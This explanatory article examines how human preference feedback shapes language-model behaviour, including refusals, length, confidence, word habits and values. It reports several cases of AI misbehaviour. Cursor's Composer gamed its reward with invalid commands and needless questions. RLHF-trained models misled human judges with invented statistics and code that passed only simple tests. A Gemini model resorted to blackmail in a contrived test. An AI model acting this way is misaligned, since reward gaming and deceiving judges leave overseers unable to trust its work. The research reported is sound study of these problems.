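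These conversations came from models that were no longer changing. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also used a fixed collection for training, and predicted much larger gains if a deployed model kept learning from its own users. Cursor, which makes programming software, now trains its coding model, Composer, this way. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can retrain and release the model as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

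Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions. Training on users' behaviour can make a model ask more questions or fewer, depending on which actions a company counts and how it converts them into a score.

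Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when the model stops helping. This is plausible for programming, where code that stays in a project is a better sign of quality than a quick click. The argument is less convincing for personal advice, because a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to complain.

### What a company would have to publish

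Outsiders could measure the effect of user reactions most directly by comparing two models trained identically, except that reactions had no weight in one model's training. They could ask both models the same questions, including questions from users with mistaken beliefs. This wouldn't require the company to release anyone's conversations. Testing several intermediate weights would be better than testing one, because the farewells in Meta's experiment became repetitive only at the highest weight.

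The company would also have to explain how it made the reward, including which reactions it counted, what share of messages received them in each kind of conversation, and which examples it removed. It should give the weight on reactions along with the typical spread of each reward's scores, because a weight of 0.3 on a reward whose scores vary widely could matter more than a weight of 0.7 on one whose scores hardly vary. If an update contained other changes, the company would need to report results with and without each of them.

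Han and colleagues come close to this standard by disclosing the weights, the amount of data, the side effects and the live results. But outsiders can't query the three models, and they don't break down flattery or accuracy by type of user in the paper. It would also help to ask some users a week later whether the advice had been good, to see how often immediate approval lasts.

Outsiders with two models and a description might still miss behaviour aimed at a small group. Williams and colleagues found that a model acting as judge could recognise the more blatant harm when it read answers to prompts like those used in training. Only the company has those prompts, so it would have to run outsiders' tests on its private conversations and publish the results for different groups of users, or let approved researchers run the tests.

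## What feedback teaches about style, confidence and refusing harmful requests

People's choices can teach a model to flatter, and may also affect how long its answers are, how it formats them, how certain it sounds and which requests it refuses. Researchers look for these effects in the labels that record people's choices and in the behaviour of trained models. A model may not learn a pattern that appears in the labels, and its behaviour may change for reasons other than feedback.

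### How to find preferences nobody was looking for

Sharma and colleagues picked their 23 features in advance, so they could find only preferences they had already thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step method that finds the features automatically.

1. Learn how paired answers differ. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four of them for each pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of some quality and negative if the second does.
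2. Describe each difference in words. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses that description to judge 300 other pairs. If its judgements don't track the feature, the researchers discard it. About 20 of the 32 features survive in a typical dataset.
3. Estimate the effect on people's choices, with length held fixed. This step fits the formula

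P(first answer chosen) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

where b is the effect of the feature. Without the last term, a preference for bulleted lists could simply be a preference for longer answers.

Movva and colleagues express each effect as a change in win rate. A figure of −31% means that people choose the answer with the feature roughly 34.5% of the time and the answer without it 65.5%, a difference of 31 percentage points.

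The first two steps don't use people's choices, so a company could run them before paying anyone to judge the answers. They show what a dataset can measure, while the third step shows what its annotators prefer. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's answers came from many models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, so its answers differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend luxury or thrift.

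Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by using them to predict people's choices. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is how often the predictor gives the first answer a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where people chose it than in a random pair where they chose the second. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that read the full text. The features did almost as well as the reward model on Arena (0.700 against 0.716) but much worse on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). They therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF, perhaps because the method uses only the answers and not the prompts.

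The features also agree fairly well with people's own accounts. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### What people chose

The researchers analysed seven datasets, after removing non-English conversations and questions with objectively correct answers. Besides the four already mentioned, they used pairs of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the open model Tülu 3. The table shows some of the results.

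| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| Arena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19% | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% | 23% |
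| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 data | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10% | 15% |

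Movva and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the choices, but a reward model can still learn from a correlation. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result on sustainability, because about three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The rejected answers had usually brought up the environment unprompted. For example, one user asked for formal outfit ideas and got a recommendation to rent or buy second-hand. A reward model trained on such pairs might also penalise sustainability in answers to people who care about it.

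An average can also hide disagreement. Annotators in Community Alignment prefer lists to prose by a wide margin overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer prose. A single reward model would steer everyone towards lists. When the researchers let the weight on this feature vary by annotator, using up to 16 of each person's conversations, their predictions improved slightly. They suggest personalising harmless preferences like this one but not political ones, so that a model doesn't tell people only what they already believe.

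### Conflicting lessons about refusals

The strongest preference in the Arena data is against refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model declined a toxic or sexual request and the other complied, and voters almost always chose the latter. Users who ask for explicit content have little reason to prefer a refusal. Answers that avoided sexual role-play also lost more often, even after the researchers removed every pair containing an outright refusal.

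The −31% covers all refusals, including needless ones that voters were right to reject. The short descriptions of the features are also only approximate. Another Arena feature, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", had an estimated effect of only +1%, which suggests that voters don't reward such content in general.

HH-RLHF's annotators, by contrast, preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests. Developers often combine datasets like these, and an ordinary reward model trained on the mix learns a compromise that depends on how many comparisons come from each source.

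Suppose a starting model refuses half of harmful requests. If the two effects in the table described the same choice between refusing and complying, the Bradley–Terry and reweighting formulas would give the following results.

| Comparisons used in training | How often people choose the refusal | Share of harmful requests refused after training at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena only | 34.5% | 7% |
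| Equal numbers from each dataset | 45.8% | 34% |
| Three from HH-RLHF for every one from Arena | 51.4% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF only | 57% | 76% |

A developer who changed the mixture to improve the model's writing could therefore unintentionally change how often it refuses dangerous requests. The actual effect would be harder to predict, because the two datasets contain different kinds of request and the numbers may overstate how much their annotators disagree. A reward model might also learn to apply a different standard to a prompt depending on which dataset it resembles. The assistant could then refuse a blunt request for dangerous instructions but comply when the same request was written as a story.

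The datasets conflict on style too. Arena voters like an informal tone, while PRISM's participants dislike it. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF.

### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the preference against refusals in Arena's votes affects a model trained on them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the votes and ran it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model test described earlier. The model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, and it picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would have scored 25%.

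They then took the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained the reward model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%. Its scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original margin of error. The comparisons came from two Arena releases that together held about 240,000 votes before filtering, so the swap changed only a small part of the data.

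This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the two reward models differed only in those labels. But nobody trained an assistant with either reward model, and a company's assistant would also learn about refusals from other parts of its training. The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

The same votes also affect Arena's rankings. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes and recalculated the scores, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo-style scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer trying to improve its model's position in the original ranking would have had a reason to make the model refuse less.

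Correcting a dataset can also make a reward model worse in other ways. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a false preference for bold text and lists, then removed every comparison with a formatting bias. This partly fixed the bias but substantially lowered the reward model's score on RewardBench. Deleting a comparison discards everything else the model could have learned from it, whereas reversing it keeps the example and changes which response is marked as preferred.

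### Length

The clearest early evidence that feedback changes a model's style concerns the length of its answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. One of their datasets was WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions and chose the longer one only 55.7% of the time. After training on this data, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230.

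The reward had also risen, but nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain remained. Length mattered less on two other datasets, where 27% and 53% remained.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, almost as often as answers from ordinary training (58%). Length alone doesn't explain this preference, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than the answers trained for length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetition and padding, so the model could reach the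 target only by becoming more descriptive.

Attempts to remove the bias had mixed results. Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the link between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the same balancing produced shorter answers that the simulated judges preferred.

Reward models can exaggerate the patterns in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human and model judgements of pairs of answers that differed in a single feature. The models' judgements differed from the majority human judgement in 39.4% of cases. In widely used training data, these features were unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers, which gave the models a shortcut for predicting which answer was chosen.

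A more recent experiment measured how much training can enlarge a known bias. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ended each answer with a first name that signalled a gender and an ethnicity. They then simulated 60 annotators whose average bias towards the favoured names was about 1 point of log-odds, enough to make them choose the answer with the favoured name 73% of the time when the answers were otherwise equal. Direct preference optimisation on these choices raised the model's use of favoured names from 50% to 96%.

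Ferrara and colleagues reduced this effect by estimating each annotator's bias separately from the quality of the answers. Their method removed 81–95% of the shift in the simulated data. With real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in length that ordinary training caused, without lowering judged quality.

They also prove that the choices alone can't establish whether a shared preference is a bias. In their model, an annotator reacts to an answer's true reward plus a personal bonus if it has some attribute, such as being long. Adding an amount c to the true reward of every long answer and subtracting c from every annotator's bonus leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices can't show whether long answers are better or everyone overrates them. But c multiplies the trained language model's odds of giving a long answer by e^(β × c), so someone has to decide which explanation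 to act on, just as Movva and colleagues had to decide that Arena's voters were wrong about refusals.

### Sounding certain

Models' overconfidence may come more from what people reject than from what they like. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2023 and earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models rarely expressed doubt unprompted. When prompted to state their confidence, they expressed certainty more often than uncertainty, and 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

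To find the source, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. The early versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. The researchers measured this change after training, but the versions may also have differed in other ways.

The labels suggest how feedback could have contributed. Hedging appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers. People therefore mildly disliked hedging but did not favour confident language. A public reward model trained on this data penalised hedging much more strongly. It gave an average score of 4.03 to openings that simply stated an answer, 0.82 to those that stressed certainty and −1.86 to those that hedged.

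Readers treat an answer without any hedging as confident. In an experiment with trivia questions, people relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on statements such as "I'm certain". A model that has stopped expressing doubt can therefore mislead people as much as one that claims to be certain.

The HH-RLHF result in Movva and colleagues' table fits this account. Annotators disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected. They probably had good reason to when the model was dodging an easy question, but the label doesn't distinguish dodging from honest doubt.

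### Wrong answers that persuade

More seriously, feedback may teach models to convince people of false claims. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that it does, although later work has cast doubt on the result.

Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the brief checks people made in a pilot study. People then judged the models' output from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

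| Task and reward | Rise in how often people approved answers | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate than before. The models invented statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed people's simple tests and failed harder ones. The judges used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

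In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had made honesty nearly impossible on the story task. The program cut each story off so early that the model lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. In their reproduction, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

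Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Arena-trained reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, yet the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. But they didn't repeat the human study, and they retested only one of the three set-ups. On the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the prompts.

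Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that real judges can't read a long document every time they check an answer. The second point has some merit, since people do rate answers about documents they haven't read. But a company would normally let its model read the document, and the 2024 paper didn't mention that its model couldn't. The results still support a narrower finding, that a model may learn to sound convincing if it can't find the correct answer and is trained on rewards from a judge that can't check it.

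### Overused words

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model to continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. One was trained only on text, and the other also had later training that included human preferences. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the first version's output and 124.9 times in the second's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the percentage increase means little because the first version used the word only about once.

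To test whether people's preferences could be responsible, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content but differed in how many of these words they contained. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. Almost half failed the checks on attention and speed. The rest chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

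The preference is real but very weak. Under the reweighting formula at β = 4, it would make the wordier abstract only about 1.5 times as likely relative to the plainer one, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. Annotators may like some individual words much more than this average suggests, or another part of the training, such as imitation of example answers, may have caused most of the increase. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on the choices they collected, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

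Models have some stylistic habits before they receive any feedback. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that a Llama 3.1 model trained only on text already used em dashes and Markdown formatting. It argues that models learn these habits from the text and that RLHF then amplifies them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that RLHF is probably the decisive reason chatbots correct themselves for emphasis so often, but concedes that this is an inference. It compared human writing with the output of finished models, which can't show which stage of training was responsible.

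## How much behaviour comes from human feedback rather than other training

Training on example answers often does more than preference training to set a model's opinions and safety behaviour. This partly supports people who would rather test a finished model than study its feedback data, since they expect feedback to be only one influence among many. But models trained on human feedback wrote many of the example answers, so people's judgements may still affect the result indirectly.

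### When a model's opinions form

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions models expressed during training. They started with four models trained only on text, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions adapted from PRISM, on 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

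Each model first learned to imitate example answers from one of two datasets. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 in conversations with real users, and Alpaca's came from an older OpenAI model responding to mostly machine-written instructions. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The models quickly picked up these tendencies. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points, even though the makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions rather than to hold a view on immigration.

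The researchers then trained the models on preference comparisons from HH-RLHF, which people labelled, and UltraFeedback, which an AI judge labelled. They tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changed opinions very little, because the chosen and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in style. This conclusion doesn't fit all their results. SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for immigration by 18 points, more than imitating Alpaca had, and support for action on climate change by 27 points.

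To see what preference training could do with a clearer signal, they had a model write pairs of answers, one for and one against each topic, for 9,453 prompts. They trained one copy of each model with the supporting answers marked as chosen, and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for the smaller Llama model, which had first been trained to imitate WildChat.

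| Topic | Algorithm | Change in supporting answers when labels favoured support | Change in opposing answers when labels favoured opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | DPO | +53 | +46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +15 | +2 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0 | +8 |
| Abortion | DPO | +84 | +90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +43 | 0 |
| Abortion | PPO | −1 | +1 |

With DPO, the labels alone could determine which side the model took. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and found larger changes when they weakened the penalty. But PPO had much more effect on models trained to imitate Alpaca, where labels favouring opposition to immigration raised it by 37 points. The paper reports identical changes for its Llama and Qwen models in that condition, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

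Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update, reports that two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, also get most of their safety behaviour from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. The team took versions trained only on text, trained them on Gemini's example answers, and compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Both groups behaved very similarly in tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks and difficult ethical choices. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. The result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that small open models were already sycophantic before preference training began.

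### Biases that reward models inherit

Human choices also don't fully determine what a reward model rewards. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models they are built from. They studied ten leading public reward models, some built from Llama and others from Google's Gemma. For 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

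Psychologists have compiled lists of words about individual achievement, such as "success", and about relationships, such as "love". Llama-based reward models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the relationship words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which is usually considered a small to medium effect.

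The ten reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the cause in two other ways. They found the same difference in the probabilities that text-only versions of Llama and Gemma gave these words. They also trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing.

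About 100,000 comparisons from another collection, more than twice as many as in HelpSteer3-Preference, were enough to largely remove the difference between the reward models built from Llama and Gemma. But the same amount of data didn't close the gap between either of these and a reward model built from Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to write.

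An inherited leaning can affect an assistant twice, through the starting model and through the reward. Suppose a starting model answers either "freedom" or "love", and says "freedom" 67% of the time. Annotators have no preference between the two, but the reward model has inherited a 0.2-point preference for "freedom". Under the reweighting formula, training at β = 4 raises the share of "freedom" answers to 82%. A researcher who had only the annotators' comparisons could not explain this increase from them.

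Christian and colleagues didn't train an assistant with any of these reward models, and they scored only very short answers. Later training may also override a starting model's character. In his 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert describes an open experiment he worked on in which different models ended up with similar personalities after training on the same written traits. Inherited leanings may therefore matter most on subjects that the later training data barely covers.

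### The goblin habit

A reward can also change behaviour well outside the setting it was made for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the source until after GPT-5.4, when it noticed that these words were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

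The system prompt for the Nerdy style asked for playful language, which explains part of the model's use of "goblin" and "gremlin". But OpenAI also compared answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher than answers with neither.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning spread the habit and that reusing the model's answers as training examples then strengthened it. It found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of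 its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI doesn't say whether human judgements went into the Nerdy reward. It could have come from people's choices, from an AI judge with a description of the personality, or from both. The case shows that a narrow reward can have broad effects, but it isn't evidence about human feedback. It also shows a weakness in comparisons between training stages. A researcher who examined only GPT-5.5 might have found the habit after imitation training and blamed the example answers, even though a reward used on earlier models had probably caused it.

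### What companies disclose about the mix

OpenAI and Anthropic name many of the ingredients of their latest models' training, but not the amounts. The two main documents on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers safety, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is the form that European law requires. Anthropic describes its use of crowdworkers for Claude in the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and summarises the training of several other recent models on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

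| Ingredient | GPT-6 Astra | Recent Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Not named; the company and its vendors "create data" for many tasks | Crowdworkers do "preference selection" |
| Data from users | Interactions with ChatGPT, Codex and similar products, subject to users' settings | Feedback, bug reports and data that users agreed to share |
| Data from other models | Synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models | Synthetic data from other models |
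| Automatic scoring | Reinforcement learning to improve reasoning; no list of rewards | An automated system graded some programming exercises |
| Written rules | Guidelines and policies that the model learns to follow | The constitution, whose values set the goal of later training |
| Share of each | Not given | Not given |

In the European form, human judgements would belong under "other sources of data", but OpenAI doesn't mention them there. Its two-sentence entry gives only one example, which is data that experienced professionals created to represent their work. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI used any human comparisons, or how many.

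AI supervision is growing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra is its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. The supervising models could have graded answers, watched for misbehaviour or done both.

Anthropic has used AI feedback to shape Claude's personality since at least 2024. Amanda Askell, who led that work, explained the process in an interview that Lambert quotes. A model wrote questions relevant to a desired trait, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the trait, "without any human data". Human judgement still had a role, because Askell wrote the traits and Anthropic's researchers closely checked how each one changed the model. Lambert notes that such training was largely missing from the public literature as of mid-2026, and that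 outsiders can't check whether companies train their models the way they say they do.

### Why a percentage wouldn't settle it

Publishing the proportions of each type of training data would help, but the quantity of data is a poor guide to its influence. Movva and colleagues sharply raised a reward model's safety score by reversing just 1,000 of Arena's votes. A company could accurately report that human comparisons made up a tiny fraction of its data, even though those comparisons might determine which requests the model refused.

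Researchers also cannot always say how much of a behaviour comes from each training stage. In the earlier example of sycophancy, at β = 4, a 60% preference for agreement raised the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 56% in one model but from 2% to only 9% in another. Suppose imitation training is what raises agreement from 2% to 20%. Feedback then adds 36 percentage points after imitation training but only 7 without it. Both numbers are correct, because the two kinds of training multiply each other's effects.

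Other kinds of training can also carry the influence of earlier human feedback. A company may train an AI judge on human comparisons before using it to replace them, and may revise its written rules after people complain about a model's answers. Example answers may come from a model that was itself trained on feedback. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals or near-refusals, a habit they trace to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The apparent effect of imitation in their experiment may therefore include the effect of judgements OpenAI's annotators made years earlier.

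Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* shows that a model can pick up traits from another model by training on its answers. The researchers trained a text-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, but changed which model had written the answers. After training on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Training on OLMo's original answers, which came from other companies' models, largely removed both behaviours. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended much less on which model had written the answers.

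About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's stopped most of the confusion about the year, but removing the prompts altogether had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that the model may still learn the behaviour from milder signs of it elsewhere in the data. A company that removed its human comparisons and saw no change would therefore have only weak evidence that the comparisons hadn't mattered.

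### Changing only the human labels

The experiment with reversed labels in *Value Drifts* comes close to what is needed, but no person chose between those answers. A test of human feedback would start with real human comparisons and train three copies of the same model, changing only the labels between them. The prompts, pairs of answers, algorithm, β and any other rewards would stay the same.

| Copy | Source of the labels | What comparing it with the first copy would show |
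|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original human choices | – |
| 2 | Coin flips | What the human choices contributed |
| 3 | An AI judge following written rules | What human choices add to, or change from, AI feedback |

Replacing the human choices with coin flips is better than deleting the comparisons, because all three copies still train on the same text for the same time. If the method uses a reward model, the coin-flip version will probably keep some of the leanings it inherited from its language model. The first copy's reward model starts with the same leanings, so comparing the two copies shows how far human choices changed them. Researchers should repeat the training several times with different random seeds and measure opinions, refusals, length and sycophancy separately, since feedback might largely determine one and barely affect another.

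A small difference between the first and third copies would be hard to interpret if the AI judge had been trained on human comparisons. It might mean that people's choices were unnecessary, or that the judge had learned to reproduce them.

A second round could measure the indirect influence. The first and second copies would each answer the same new prompts, and researchers would train two fresh text-only models, each to imitate one set of answers, with no preference training. If the two new models consistently differed, human feedback would have influenced them through the example answers. A university group could run both rounds with public comparisons and a small open model. To test a commercial chatbot, the company would have to run both rounds with its own data and keep its AI judges and written rules unchanged throughout.

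## Does it matter who gives the feedback?

It matters who gives the feedback if groups judge answers differently and training carries those differences into the model. Replacing human labels with coin flips would show how much people's choices affect a model, but not whether it matters who made them. In any group, some ratings may not express a settled preference.

### How much people differ

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferences of 1,500 English speakers, including samples matched to census data in the UK and the US. Participants chose their own topics and rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Most wanted factual answers, but they disagreed widely about how important it was that a model match their values.

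The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating them. A small Llama model fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, because samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the ten leading models clearly. Groups also talked about different things, with older participants discussing elections and travel more than younger ones. But people still preferred different answers when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

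Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. When all 100 were men, participants who weren't men tended to be worse off than when a representative group of 100 chose. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the whole population was slightly higher than with a representative group, but non-white participants were less satisfied.

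No single model would have pleased everyone. When the most popular model in the US sample was shown alongside three others, it was the participant's favourite only 45% of the time. But the simulation chose among models that were already trained, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a model on one group's ratings.

The survey behind Community Alignment was ten times as large. Zhang and colleagues questioned 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests that emphasised reason and social change, religion and tradition, personal autonomy, or economic and physical security. Substantial numbers of people in every country preferred each of these combinations of values, so a national average would describe many of them badly.

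The 21 models in the survey varied much less. Their answers in English almost all leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Their answers leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards tradition and security in Hindi.

### Why weak effects on individuals can change a ranking

These differences between people don't follow demographic lines closely. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 requests, most of them borderline. Age, education, politics, personality and other traits explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the requests explained 27%. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, and men, liberals and more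 educated people tended to give lower ones.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* comes to a similar conclusion with far more people. In HUMAINE, a participant talks to two anonymous models at once and compares them on four qualities and overall. By June 2026, 23,707 people in the UK and the US had taken part and cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies need human judgements and detailed information about the people who give them.

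Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity explain about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in optional comments, though its headline finding presents this as 1% of how individuals judge. For judgement style, such as whether someone preferred one model on every quality or accepted a trade-off, it reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Neither figure measures which model people picked, but a program that predicted this from the conversation was right about 66% of the time, and adding information about the rater barely improved its accuracy.

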